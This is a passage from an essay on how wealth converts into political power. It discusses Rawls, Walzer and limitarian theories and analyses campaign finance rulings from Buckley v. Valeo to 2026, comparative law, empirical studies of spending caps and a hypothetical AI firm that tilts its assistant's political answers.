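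Rawls would see a larger gap between the founder's chances and the nurse's, but he would see the same gap if an advertisement had moved as many votes. Walzer could object even though Larkfield paid nobody, because people trusted the assistant for being good at recipes and tax forms, and the firm used that trust to win votes.

Kolodny's view best explains why the secrecy matters. He allows elected representatives to sway voters by rational argument but not by deception or manipulation, and the same distinction plausibly applies to a firm. If the assistant openly argued for Larkfield's side, voters could weigh its arguments and allow for its bias. When its answers are secretly tilted, voters' own influence becomes less informed and less autonomous. Dworkin saw nothing wrong with people gaining influence through study or achievement, so he might accept an assistant that became influential because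 it was accurate. But he valued politics as a search for the right answer, and a firm that secretly tilts its assistant's answers is not taking part in that search.

A limit on personal wealth might not prevent this, since a founder with a modest fortune could make the same adjustment. Icardi accepts that inequalities of power with other causes need other remedies.

### A government that cannot leave

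Finally, suppose that Larkfield's assistant is fair again, but the government uses the firm's systems to pay pensions, collect taxes and book hospital appointments, and would need three years to replace them. The firm says it will withdraw from the country if the 5 per cent fine becomes law. Even if its opponents won all 400 seats, they would have to choose between imposing the fine and paying next month's pensions. Until the government can replace the systems, they cannot effectively contest the firm's position on the fine, so Larkfield has political control over that decision.

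The firm might say that it would only be withdrawing a service. Lovett's *Wealth, Power, and Equality* answers this with the example of a doctor who has the only cure for your fatal illness and will supply it if you become his servant. If he refuses to treat you, he leaves you no worse off than if he had never existed, but he clearly has power over you. The firm might also say that the government signed its contracts freely. Lovett thinks people can consent to someone's power over them, as patients normally do with doctors, but only if they have decent alternatives and can change their minds. A government that needs three years to leave no longer meets either condition.

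Kenworthy, in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy*, mentions an influential adage that governments in capitalist societies depend on private firms. Usually they depend on thousands of firms, and when one leaves, its competitors can take over much of its business. Depending on a single firm, such as Larkfield, for pensions is more dangerous, but even Larkfield's control has limits. It probably could not decide the country's abortion law, because few legislators would believe it would abandon its contracts over that issue. If it did stop the pensions, the government might seize its systems.

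| Test | Original case | Rival spends as much | Assistant secretly tilted | Government cannot leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls, Scanlon and Kolodny: is wealth giving some people better opportunities for influence? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walzer: did the firm gain influence merely because it held another good? | Depends on why legislators cut the fine | Depends on the same question, for both firms | Yes | Yes, if the threat works |
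| Dworkin: does the influence have an unjust source? | Depends on whether the fortune is just | Depends on whether both fortunes are just | Probably | Depends on whether the fortune is just |
| Icardi: would the founder's wealth let her dominate decisions despite formal barriers? | Depends on her threat to move jobs | Depends on both founders' threats | Not because of the tilt | Probably |
| Control: are organised opponents unable to win? | No, except perhaps on the fine | No, unless the rivals agree | No | Yes, on the fine, for three years |

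Rawls, Scanlon and Kolodny object in all four cases because they compare the founder with other citizens, but their objection does little to show which case is the most dangerous. The test of control identifies the danger in the last case but misses the unfairness in the first. A policy aimed only at preventing control could let Larkfield outspend everybody forever, while a policy aimed only at equal chances might focus entirely on campaign money and overlook a software contract.

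### A line or a range?

One way to measure a firm's power is by the size of the opposition it can defeat. Suppose that without Larkfield's money, the 5 per cent fine would have an even chance of passing if 52 per cent of voters supported it. With Larkfield's money, the fine needs 58 per cent support for the same chance. If Larkfield also owned the main news sites, the fine might need 75 per cent.

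There is no natural point between 52 and 75 per cent at which influence becomes control. Calling a required majority of 75 per cent "control" means judging that citizens should not need so large a majority to get their way. The case is different in kind when the government cannot do without the firm, because winning over more voters then no longer helps at all. Influence therefore shades into control over a wide range, but the top of the range is fairly clear. A firm may also reach the top on one decision and be nowhere near it on others.

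Icardi's limit on wealth would have to be a specific sum, and if the rich already dominate politics, they will push for a high one. She would therefore make the limit a precondition of democracy. Citizens could contest its level but not abolish it, much as they may amend their electoral system but not abandon political equality. She admits that this may not solve the present problem, because existing democracies can no longer set the limit in advance.

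### What evidence would each test need?

Larkfield's 20 victories are weak evidence for any of the tests. If each of its 60 candidates had a 25 per cent chance of winning without its money, they would win 15 races on average. If the races were also independent, they would win 20 or more by luck about one time in eleven.

To apply Rawls's test, researchers would have to compare the political success of rich and poor people with the same talent and motivation. But wealth affects talent and motivation, so holding them constant may hide part of the unfairness. Scanlon's and Kolodny's accounts are easier to apply because records of who meets ministers and what airtime costs are direct evidence of unequal opportunity, whatever the meetings and advertisements achieve.

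Walzer's test depends on officials' reasons. Private emails or an experiment like Kalla and Broockman's might reveal those reasons. Voting records alone do not, since donors tend to back politicians who already agree with them. *Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* finds that wealthy people think more highly of the politicians who receive more of their money, but this doesn't reveal officials' reasons either.

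Researchers could test Icardi's limit by comparing countries that have equally strict rules on political money but different concentrations of wealth. Persson and Sundell found no link with economic inequality, which counts slightly against her view, but their surveys could not pick out anyone like Larkfield's founder.

The best evidence of control would be a determined and popular campaign that failed because of Larkfield. A lack of opposition proves little, since people may stay quiet because they are content or because they think resistance is hopeless. Even without such a campaign, a government that depends on the firm could try paying pensions without its systems for a month. If the money arrived on time, Larkfield's threat to leave would lose much of its force.

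## Can law block the conversion?

The town of Birch pays for campaigns from taxes and caps private gifts at the price of a restaurant meal. An American town could not copy this system. US courts let governments limit gifts to candidates, but in 2006 the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits of $200 to $400 as too low. The courts do not let governments limit independent political spending, however rich the spender. Canada limits both, and Britain has capped candidates' spending since 1883. These differences reflect a dispute about whether a government may restrict some people's political spending to make citizens' influence more equal.

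### What the Court struck down in 1976

After the Watergate scandal, Congress limited both campaign donations and campaign spending. From 1974 nobody could give a candidate more than $1,000 per election, or independently spend more than $1,000 a year to elect or defeat a particular candidate. Most candidates for the House of Representatives could use no more than $25,000 of their own money. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court kept the limits on donations but struck down the limits on spending. It also upheld disclosure rules and public funding for presidential campaigns, according to the Federal Election Commission's official summary of the case.

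The justices reasoned that a candidate may promise a vote or a contract in return for a large gift. Someone who buys advertisements without consulting the candidate has less chance to strike such a bargain, and the advertisements may not help the candidate. The spending limit also restricted a great deal of speech. Under it, a person who paid for one quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a big-city newspaper would have committed a federal crime.

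Defenders of the limits also argued that the limits would make people's ability to influence elections more equal. The justices replied that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. The defenders had cited cases in which the Court struck down poll taxes and high fees for candidates, but the justices said those cases stopped governments from excluding people from elections based on wealth and did not justify limiting what anybody could say.

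This reasoning protects the hotel owner who spent $50 million on her own race for governor. The justices even saw an advantage in such spending, because a candidate who funds her own campaign depends less on donors.

Some justices thought it made little sense to treat campaign gifts differently from campaign spending. Chief Justice Warren Burger, whose dissent the Hoover Institution quotes, believed that limits on gifts had the same faults as limits on spending and should also have been struck down. Justice Byron White would have upheld both kinds of limits.

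### Rawls's reply

Rawls sided with White and called the decision "profoundly dismaying". He thought the justices had focused too much on corruption. The rich can control elections without bribing anyone, he argued, by paying for candidates who share their political aims. He noted that the same Court had required electoral districts of equal population so that each citizen would have an "equally effective voice". If that goal could justify redrawing every district in a state, Rawls saw no reason why it could not justify some limits on spending.

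Rawls compared *Buckley* to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Court struck down a law limiting bakers to sixty hours of work a week. The justices held that the law violated the freedom of bakers and their employers to agree on working hours. They treated the outcome of this bargaining as fair, even though a baker with rent to pay had far less power than his employer. The Court abandoned this approach in the 1930s. Rawls thought that in *Buckley* the Court risked repeating the mistake in politics, by accepting the result of a contest between people with very unequal means. In his view, the results of economic and political competition are acceptable only if the background conditions are just.

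Rawls compared acceptable limits to the rules of order at a meeting, which decide who speaks when but do not forbid any opinion. He set three conditions for limits meant to achieve fair value. First, they must not restrict the content of speech. Second, they must not place an undue burden on any political group. He thought a ban on large donations does not unduly burden the rich, but a ban on political speech in certain public places might unduly burden poor groups that cannot afford to advertise. Third, they must be rationally designed to achieve fair value, so a limit is unacceptable once people know of an alternative that works equally well and restricts much less.

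The 1974 limits easily meet the first condition but less clearly meet the third. Rawls admitted that they might well have been ineffective, and defended them as reasonable attempts given what people knew. But the $1,000 cap, worth about $6,000 in today's money, was low enough to stop a neighbourhood association from taking out a newspaper advertisement. A $1 million cap would restrict hardly anybody and still stop the largest fortunes from dominating a campaign.

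### The case against limits

The free speech case against spending limits is that they restrict speech even if money itself is not speech. To reach many people, a speaker has to pay for printing, airtime or a website. A law that let everyone criticise the president but limited each person to $50 of paper and ink would restrict criticism of the president.

Lawmakers who limit election spending must also decide whether to exempt the press. The 1974 law exempted news stories, commentary and editorials, so a newspaper owner could attack a candidate every day, while a reader who spent $1,001 on a reply would have broken the law. Without the exemption, the government would be limiting what newspapers print about elections. A limit meant to make influence more equal would therefore either increase the power of media owners or give officials power over the news.

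The legislators who write campaign spending limits want to be re-elected, and a low cap hurts them less than it hurts challengers because their names are already familiar. Nobody can measure whether citizens have equal chances of influence, so courts would find it hard to tell an honest attempt to achieve fair value from an attempt to silence opponents. Voters also have an interest in hearing what other people would pay to tell them.

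Unpopular causes sometimes need a few rich supporters. Eugene McCarthy challenged President Johnson over the Vietnam War in 1968 with large gifts from a handful of wealthy people, among them Stewart Mott, an heir to a General Motors fortune. Both men were plaintiffs in *Buckley*, alongside the conservative senator James Buckley and the New York Civil Liberties Union. Under a $1,000 limit on contributions, McCarthy would have had to find thousands of small donors before most people had heard of his campaign.

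These objections are strong against low limits and against any system in which politicians set the limits without supervision, but they are weaker against a high cap. Nobody needs $25 million to be heard, and a rule that stopped Leading the Future's founders from each giving that much would still have let them buy more advertising than almost any other citizen. The problem of the press remains even with a high cap, because a cap that exempts newspapers doesn't limit a rich person who buys one.

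### From Citizens United to party spending

American courts have struck down more limits on campaign money since 1976. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a case about a nonprofit corporation's film attacking Hillary Clinton, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that corporations and unions may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do so independently of candidates. An appeals court then held that people may give unlimited sums to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the $123,200 limit on the total that one donor could give to all federal candidates and parties over two years.

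The Court also rejected rules meant to help poorer candidates without limiting richer ones. In 2008 it struck down a law that let opponents of self-funded candidates accept larger contributions. In 2011 it struck down an Arizona law that gave publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups outspent them. The schoolteacher who ran against the hotel owner could still receive a public grant, but not one that grew with the hotel owner's spending.

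The latest case concerned limits on what a political party could spend in consultation with its own candidates. Republican committees and two politicians, including JD Vance, sued over the limits in 2022, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The Court struck them down 6 to 3 on 30 June 2026. Martin and Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending*, describe the vote as following ideological lines. The Trump administration had declined to defend the law, so the Court appointed a lawyer to do so, and the Democratic Party's committees joined him.

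Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that the only legitimate reason to restrict campaign money is to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of such an exchange. Under that holding, Congress may not act against influence, gratitude or access, which he treated as a normal part of democracy. He also repeated the sentence from *Buckley* about relative voices. As an appeals judge in 2009, he had called it "perhaps the most important sentence in the Court's entire campaign finance jurisprudence", in an opinion reproduced in Election Judgments, a collection of court rulings.

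The two sides agreed that Congress may stop donors from evading the limit on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh thought other rules already did this. A gift to a party counts as a gift to a candidate if the donor directs it there, and parties have to disclose what they receive. He noted that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates in state elections, and that nobody had produced evidence that this led to corruption. He also worried that the limits on coordinated spending had weakened parties compared with outside groups. In the 2024 election cycle, PACs of all kinds raised $15.7 billion and parties raised $2.7 billion.

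Justice Elena Kagan's dissent traced a donation through an imaginary presidential campaign. A donor may give the candidate, John Smith, up to $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. But Smith can form a joint fundraising committee with his national party, which may accept $44,300, and fifty state parties, which may accept $10,000 each. The donor can then write one cheque for $551,300, almost 80 times the limit on gifts to Smith himself. The state parties pass their shares to the national party, often within a day or two. The national party may now use the money to pay Smith's bills, and the donor never has to say that it is for Smith.

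Kagan has the stronger argument. Kavanaugh replied that the party decides how to spend the money, but a party has a strong reason to spend it on the candidate who raised it. The lack of evidence from the states is not very reassuring, because people who trade favours for money seldom write it down, and disclosure shows the size of a gift but not anything the candidate promised in return. *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that after the ruling the Republican committee that had brought the case sent campaigns a memo advising them to let it cover costs such as polling and data modelling. The memo shows that the party was preparing to pay its candidates' bills, but not that any donor has received a favour.

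Limits on gifts from individuals and PACs are unaffected, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, a law firm's summary. An American who wants to spend money on federal elections now faces these rules:

| Use of money | Limit |
|---|---|
| Gift to a candidate | $3,500 per election |
| Gift to a state party | $10,000 a year |
| Gift to a national party committee | $44,300 a year |
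| Spending planned with a candidate | Counts as a gift to the candidate |
| Gift to a super PAC | None |
| Independent spending | None |
| Spending on one's own campaign | None |

American law can enforce Walzer's bans on buying votes and officials' decisions, but not his general rule that money should not bring political influence. It also cannot limit spending to secure what Rawls calls the fair value of the political liberties.

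### Courts that accept equality as a reason

Canada's constitution protects free expression but allows reasonable limits that a government can justify in a free and democratic society. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), Stephen Harper, a future prime minister who then led a conservative campaign group, challenged a law limiting such groups' advertising spending to $150,000 during a national election campaign, with no more than $3,000 of that in any one district. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Harper v Canada (2004)*, Justice Michel Bastarache accepted that the limits restricted political expression, but the majority upheld them because they stopped the richest from monopolising the debate. Feasby's *Libman v. Quebec (A.G.)*, an article on an earlier Canadian case, traces this approach partly to Rawls and partly to alarm at *Buckley*'s effect on American politics.

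A court that accepts equality as a reason for spending limits can also strike down limits that undermine equality. Ontario let outside groups spend only $600,000 on political advertising in the year before an election, but set no limit on political parties for the first half of that year. In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada struck the rule down by 5 to 4 in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025). The majority thought parties could drown out everyone else, leaving voters less well informed, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada strikes down Ontario's third party ad spending limits*. This partly answers the fear that politicians will write limits to suit themselves, because judges who care about equal voices have a reason to stop them. The narrow vote suggests that judges find equality a hard standard to apply.

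The European Court of Human Rights has ruled both for and against legal limits on political spending. In 1998 it ruled against a British law that limited an anti-abortion campaigner to spending £5 on leaflets about the candidates in a constituency. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by 9 votes to 8. The ACE Project, an online guide to running elections, quotes the court's concern about "distortion by powerful financial groups with advantageous access to influential media". It also notes that in earlier cases the court had objected to such bans because small parties get little news coverage and may have no other way to reach viewers.

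The group that lost in 2013 was a small charity whose advertisement showed a girl in chains in an animal's cage. A circus could have advertised its performing animals on the same channel, because that would have been commercial advertising. The ban may fail Rawls's second condition even though it favours no party, since it burdens people who want to criticise an industry more than it burdens the industry.

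### Do limits change who wins?

*How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (Fouirnaies 2021) studies more than 70,000 candidates for the British House of Commons from 1885 to 2019. It measures the effect of spending limits by using several changes to the formula for the cap, which affected some constituencies more than others. Where the cap rose, campaigns became more expensive, fewer candidates stood and sitting members gained a larger advantage. Labour candidates tended to lose out, presumably because they had less money to spend.

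Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, found much the same in Brazil, which capped spending in mayoral elections from 2016. The cap was 70 per cent of what the biggest spender in a town's previous election had spent if that was more than about 143,000 reais, and 100,000 reais otherwise. A town whose biggest spender had spent 143,000 reais therefore had to cut spending by 30 per cent, while one whose biggest spender had spent 100,000 did not have to cut it. The researchers compared towns around the point where the rule changed and found that stricter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made mayors less likely to win re-election. Schools and health services did not noticeably improve in the short run.

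Both studies are evidence against the worry that spending caps protect incumbents, but they do not settle the matter, because a cap far below the British or Brazilian ones might still leave a challenger unknown. The studies suggest that moderate caps give people of modest means a better chance of winning office, which is half of what Rawls's guarantee requires.

The other half is influence over policy, and the best evidence on that comes from Colombia. The maximum campaign gift there jumps when a town's number of registered voters passes certain thresholds, so towns of almost the same size can have different limits. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2022) found that under looser limits, the winning candidate's donors received more public contracts, worth more money. These contracts were also more likely to run late or over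 budget. But the study could count only declared donors. If strict limits led some donors to hide their gifts, their contracts would have disappeared from the figures even if they still received the same favours.

*Citizens United* made it possible to test the effect of spending bans in the United States, because about half the states had banned independent spending by corporations or unions and the others had not. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Republicans' chances of winning a seat in a state's lower house rose by about four percentage points where the ruling ended the bans. This effect is larger than the experiments on individual advertisements would suggest. Either corporate money did more than those experiments can detect, or the states differed in other ways during the Republican surge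 of 2010.

### Public money

A government can also give poorer citizens more to spend. Since 2017 Seattle has sent each registered voter four $25 vouchers that they can give to candidates for city office. *The effects of public campaign funding* (Griffith and Noonen 2022) compared Seattle with similar cities and found that the scheme raised the number of donors by about 350 per cent and total donations by 53 per cent. The number of candidates rose by 86 per cent, and incumbents did worse.

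Most people in Seattle don't use their vouchers, however. Even in 2021, a busy election year, fewer than one in ten did. In the town that divides its political airtime by spending, the donor has $40,000 after high growth and the hundred poor citizens have $2,000 between them, which gives them 4.8 per cent of the airtime. If everyone received and used $100 in vouchers, the poor citizens' share would rise to 23 per cent. If the donor used his but only ten of the poor citizens used theirs, it would rise to only 7 per cent.

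Public money also has less effect when candidates can refuse it. The federal government offers presidential nominees a grant if they agree to spend nothing else. In 2008 John McCain took $84 million on those terms. Barack Obama refused the grant, raised nearly $750 million over the whole campaign and won. No major-party nominee has taken the grant since.

Public funding also does not necessarily bring politicians closer to the public. In *Public Money Talks Too*, Kilborn and Vishwanath (2022) found that state legislators in Arizona, Connecticut and Maine who used public funding represented their districts less faithfully than those who raised private money. Small donors and party activists may care more about ideology than business donors do. Rawls could accept this result more easily than most reformers, since he wanted fair chances of influence and did not promise moderate politicians.

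### Where does the blocked money go?

In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a political committee that backed seven candidates for Seattle's city council. Vouchers could not prevent this, because Amazon was not giving to candidates. Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, argue that money in politics, like water, will find another path when a law blocks one. A company that stands to gain $1 billion from a clause in a bill will still want the clause after Congress limits donations, so it will look for the next cheapest method, which may be harder for voters to see. The justices in *Buckley* similarly wrote that people who want to buy influence would easily get around the spending limit.

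Companies do use less visible methods, including two that limits on campaign gifts would not cover. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that the charitable foundations of large American companies give more to charities in a politician's district when that politician joins a committee that matters to the company. The paper estimates that about 6 per cent of corporate charity is politically motivated, 2.5 times the companies' PAC donations. *Market-Based Lobbying* (DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues, 2016) shows that firms in Italy bought more advertising on Silvio Berlusconi's television channels while he was prime minister. The shift was largest among firms in heavily regulated industries.

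But money that takes another route may have less effect. Suppose a developer has $30,000 to spend, and independent advertising costs three times as much as a direct gift for the same effect on a candidate's chances. If a ban on large gifts leads him to spend the money on advertising instead, he gets only as much influence as a $10,000 gift would have bought. The justices in *Buckley* believed that independent spending was worth less to candidates, so they had reason to expect that limits on gifts would reduce donors' influence even if donors moved every dollar to independent spending. Amazon's spending in Seattle had little effect. Only two of its seven candidates won, perhaps because the spending itself became an issue in the campaign.

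In the British and Brazilian results, caps on spending changed who stood or who won. This also counts against the strongest version of the argument, that people with money can always find an equally good route to influence. In the United States, however, donors who reach the limit on direct gifts can give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, and these gifts are nearly as useful to a candidate as direct ones. American limits on gifts therefore probably block much less influence than limits in a country that also restricts independent spending.

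### Corporations without the power to spend

In 1899 William Clark, who owned copper mines in Montana, bribed state legislators to make him a US senator. In 1912 the state's voters passed a law banning corporate spending on elections. Montana's highest court cited this history when it upheld the law even after *Citizens United*, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2012 without hearing oral arguments.

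Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has proposed that states stop giving corporations the power to spend on elections, rather than forbid them to use it. A corporation exists because a state creates it, and has only the powers that the state gives it. Campaigners in Montana proposed such a measure in 2025. The state's attorney general rejected their first version for combining several constitutional changes in a single vote. The Montana Supreme Court agreed in January 2026, and the campaigners began redrafting the measure. Legislators in Hawaii have taken up a similar bill.

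The majority in *Citizens United* already answered this idea when it wrote that a state may not make people give up free speech in return for the advantages of forming a corporation. Moore's supporters reply that nobody has a right to powers the state never granted. A court that accepted this reply would have to explain why a state could not also create newspaper companies without the power to criticise the governor.

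The measure would also not limit political spending by the richest individuals. It could stop a company from making a gift like Anthropic's $20 million to Public First Action if the money went to elections in Montana, but it would not affect Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave to Leading the Future as individuals. Maine voters tried to limit such gifts in 2024 by capping donations to super PACs at $5,000, but a federal judge blocked the law in July 2025. Its supporters appealed, hoping to persuade a higher court that a gift to a super PAC can be part of a corrupt bargain even when the super PAC's spending is independent.

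### Answers that nobody paid for

All these rules apply to people who give or spend money. Suppose Larkfield, the firm with the popular AI assistant, wants Jane Reed to win a seat in the US Congress. If it lets her campaign use its best system for free, it makes an illegal corporate gift. If, without consulting her, it programs the assistant to tell users to vote for her, it is probably spending money independently. That is legal, but the company has to report it once the cost passes $250 in a year.

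If the assistant merely describes Reed's policies more warmly than her opponent's, election law hardly applies. To avoid vagueness, the justices in *Buckley* read the spending limit to cover only messages with express words such as "vote for" or "defeat", and the definition of independent spending is still limited to such messages. Each answer also costs a fraction of a cent, and Larkfield would have paid to run the assistant anyway. The company might also claim the exemption for news and commentary. Critics object that spending limits favour whoever owns a newspaper, and this objection is stronger when a company owns an assistant that talks to millions of voters separately.

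Most recent American laws on AI in elections deal with fake images and recordings. More than half the states restrict them or require labels, though in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws on the subject. These laws do not address slanted answers from language models, which need not contain anything fake. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" comes closer, because it requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. But it does not cover the versions that voters use at home, and it lets officials with their own political interests judge what counts as neutral.

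The European Union has gone further. Since October 2025 its rules on political advertising have covered messages designed to influence an election or a vote on a law, including those an organisation produces in-house. A company could therefore have to label its message and say who was behind it even if it paid no one else to carry it. The rules exempt opinions for which a publisher takes editorial responsibility, so an AI company's obligations depend largely on whether it can call itself a publisher. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed a cheap way for small campaigns to reach voters but left the companies' own systems in place.

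The EU's AI Act also treats systems *intended* to influence voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. An assistant sold for recipes and tax forms would probably not count as intended to influence voting unless a regulator could prove that its maker had biased it on purpose. Another part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that uses deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator might struggle to show that a slightly warmer description of Jane Reed had caused a voter such harm.

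A law that required neutral answers would conflict with Rawls's first condition, because officials would have to read the answers and decide which opinions were favoured too much. The law could avoid this by instead requiring Larkfield to publish the standing instructions it gives its assistant. Voters would then learn of any tilt the company had written into the instructions, but not of one it had produced in training.

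## Is blocking the conversion the right line to draw?

Spending caps, public grants and lobbying rules leave fortunes alone and try to stop people from using them to buy political power. This approach is called insulation, and the town of Birch uses it. Some critics think some wealth will always get past such rules, so a society has to spread or cap the wealth itself. Others would limit what political power can deliver, so that there is less reason to buy it. A more radical view is that wealth is already power over people, even if none of it reaches politics.

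### What insulation keeps

Suppose a chemist makes $200 million from a cheap battery that saves two million households $100 a year each. Together, the households save as much every year as she has made in total. If a cap on wealth had led her to stop work at $10 million, many of them might still be paying the old price. Blocking the conversion lets her keep the money and only stops her from using it to choose the energy minister. It targets what people object to and leaves in place an inequality that benefits almost everyone.

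Defenders of large fortunes should find this attractive. Robeyns cites the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw, who argues that the rich deserve their wealth, though he calls his work on the subject "amateur political philosophy". In 2025, when the New York politician Zohran Mamdani said he didn't think there should be billionaires, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that "billionaires make the rest of us richer, not poorer". Sublation Magazine's *Four Reasons Why We Should Not Have Billionaires* (2025) quotes and rejects this reply.

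Neither defence justifies giving the rich more political power. The chemist may deserve $200 million for her battery, but it gives her no claim to more say over abortion law than a nurse has. If she owed her fortune to a subsidy she had lobbied for, the fortune would be hard to defend as either deserved or useful. People who defend large fortunes therefore have their own reason to want a barrier between money and politics.

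### Why the barrier leaks

Edmundson, who borrows the term "insulation strategy" from the philosopher Martin O'Neill, doubts that such a barrier can last where wealth is very unequal. He expects the rich to weaken the rules through the legislature, or to gain enough influence over the courts to get them struck down. American judges have struck down many such rules since 1976, but their views on free speech may explain this just as well as any influence of the rich.

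Robeyns considers the objection, based on Walzer, that governments should keep wealth from turning into political power and leave the wealth itself alone. Dean Machin, for example, proposes making the super-rich choose between a 100 per cent tax on wealth above a certain level and losing some political rights. Robeyns replies that a billionaire who had given up her vote could still fund a think tank or talk privately to a minister. Rich people also meet future officials at school, at university and in expensive clubs. A government could ban selective private schools and build mixed neighbourhoods, but it cannot choose people's friends.

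This shows that insulation is imperfect, but Robeyns needs to show that a cap on wealth would work better. Spending limits in Britain and Brazil changed who ran for office or who won, even though rich people there kept their fortunes and connections. Her reply is most convincing for the very largest fortunes. If Birch's rules kept 99.9% of a $30 billion fortune out of politics, $30 million would still get through.

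### Why Rawls rejected welfare-state capitalism

Many readers took Rawls's first book as a defence of *welfare-state capitalism*, in which private owners hold the productive assets while the state keeps markets working and supports people who do badly in them. Rawls accepted responsibility for leaving room for this misreading, and later rejected the system. According to Edmundson, his main reason was that it does not try to guarantee the fair value of the political liberties, since it sets no limit on inequalities of wealth. Rawls also thought that it did too little for equality of opportunity, and that however generous its benefits, other citizens would come to see recipients as dependents instead of partners in a common enterprise.

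Rawls compared five economic systems. He rejected unregulated capitalism and a socialist command economy because neither is designed to satisfy his principles of justice. He also rejected welfare-state capitalism, which left two systems. *Property-owning democracy* keeps productive assets in private hands but spreads their ownership widely. *Liberal socialism* puts the major means of production under public ownership but keeps free elections, civil liberties and markets. Rawls thought the choice between them should depend on a country's history and traditions.

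If Alder had welfare-state capitalism, its richest hundred residents could keep half the property as long as their taxes paid for decent benefits. The quarry owner could still finance every serious candidate for the council. If Alder were a property-owning democracy, it would tax inheritances and large holdings until most households owned part of the quarry or a similar asset, so that no single resident could outspend all the rest.

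Edmundson thinks that even widely spread private ownership is too risky, because owners could build up large holdings again. He prefers public ownership partly because people can check it. A court could easily find out whether the public owned the banks and railways, but it would struggle to decide whether a shareholder owned enough to endanger other people's political influence. He adds that control is separate from income, so public ownership of the largest firms would not require everyone to be equally rich. Keeping private holdings equal would require restrictions on sales, loans and gifts, and perhaps a bureaucracy so large that it threatened political equality.

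But officials who control the banks and the largest employers could also threaten political equality. They could lend to towns that voted for them and refuse loans to opposition newspapers. Edmundson replies that public ownership need not mean central control, and points to a scheme by the economist John Roemer in which profit-seeking firms pay their earnings to all citizens as a dividend. In that scheme, however, the state would still offer easier credit to some firms than to others. A court may also find it much harder to tell who controls a bank than who owns it on paper.

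Thomas (2019), in *Edmundson on Neo-Liberalism*, agrees that a constitution should guarantee fair value, though he favours property-owning democracy. He denies that fairness would reduce prosperity. On his account, the rich stop relying on public schools, hospitals and pensions, and their shared interests lead them to support cuts without any need for a conspiracy. Families in the middle then borrow heavily to buy the private schooling and well-placed homes that give their children a good start. Asset prices rise until they crash, and the rich, who own a wider range of assets, recover first. If Thomas is right, large inequalities are less useful than defenders of insulation suppose. He thinks the economic evidence is clear, but his account has many steps, and a government might prevent some of them without spreading wealth, for example by regulating mortgages.

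### Would a cap on wealth work?

Robeyns would set an upper limit on wealth. As Timmer (2018) summarises her democratic argument in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, political equality requires that nobody have more or less influence just because of their wealth. Excessive wealth gives the rich this kind of extra influence, so a society has a reason to limit such wealth, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

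Caranti and Alì note that Robeyns, unusually, defines too much wealth in absolute terms. An absolute limit suits a theory about what people need to flourish, but it is less suited to political influence, which depends on what rivals can spend. Icardi's relative limit accounts for this.

Timmer reports and answers two objections that Alexandru Volacu and Adelin Costin Dumitru raised to the democratic argument. Their *incentive objection* assumes that Robeyns wants a 100 per cent tax on income above the limit. Suppose a surgeon at the limit could earn another $1 million next year. If the government took 60 per cent, it would collect $600,000. If it took everything, she might not do the extra work, and the government would collect nothing. Volacu and Dumitru add that generous rich people would have no surplus to spend on fighting climate change or helping new democracies.

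Timmer replies that a government could limit wealth in other ways. His example is a scheme named after Eugenio Rignano, which taxes inherited money more heavily each time it passes to a new generation. With rates of, say, 30, 70 and 100 per cent for the first, second and third transfers, a founder who leaves $1 billion passes $700 million to her daughter. If the daughter keeps it all, her son gets $210 million of it, and his children get none. Each generation can still pass on most of what it earned itself, so people keep a strong reason to work.

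The Rignano scheme is a good way to prevent dynasties, but the founder keeps the whole billion while she lives. Most large AI fortunes are too new to have been inherited, so the scheme would preserve incentives by sparing the donors who worry people most now.

Timmer doubts that the generous rich distribute money fairly, and points out that people who are merely well off can pool their donations. Robeyns (2023), in *Why Limitarianism?*, answers that her limit covers the money people keep, not money they have transferred to a charity or company. She admits that she still has to say where personal wealth ends and an organisation's wealth begins. That boundary matters for politics because the founder of Larkfield, the AI firm that spent $50 million on elections, could give her shares to a foundation, live on a teacher's salary and, as head of the foundation, still decide which candidates got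 the next $50 million.

Volacu and Dumitru's *efficacy objection* is that a cap would not secure political equality. Like Freiman, they point out that people with equal wealth may spend different amounts on politics, and they add that people who care about politics can pool their money. Timmer accepts that a cap is only part of the solution but thinks it would still help, because political spending would require a more similar sacrifice from each person and people's interests would differ less. It would also slow the inheritance of useful connections, which tend to come with money.

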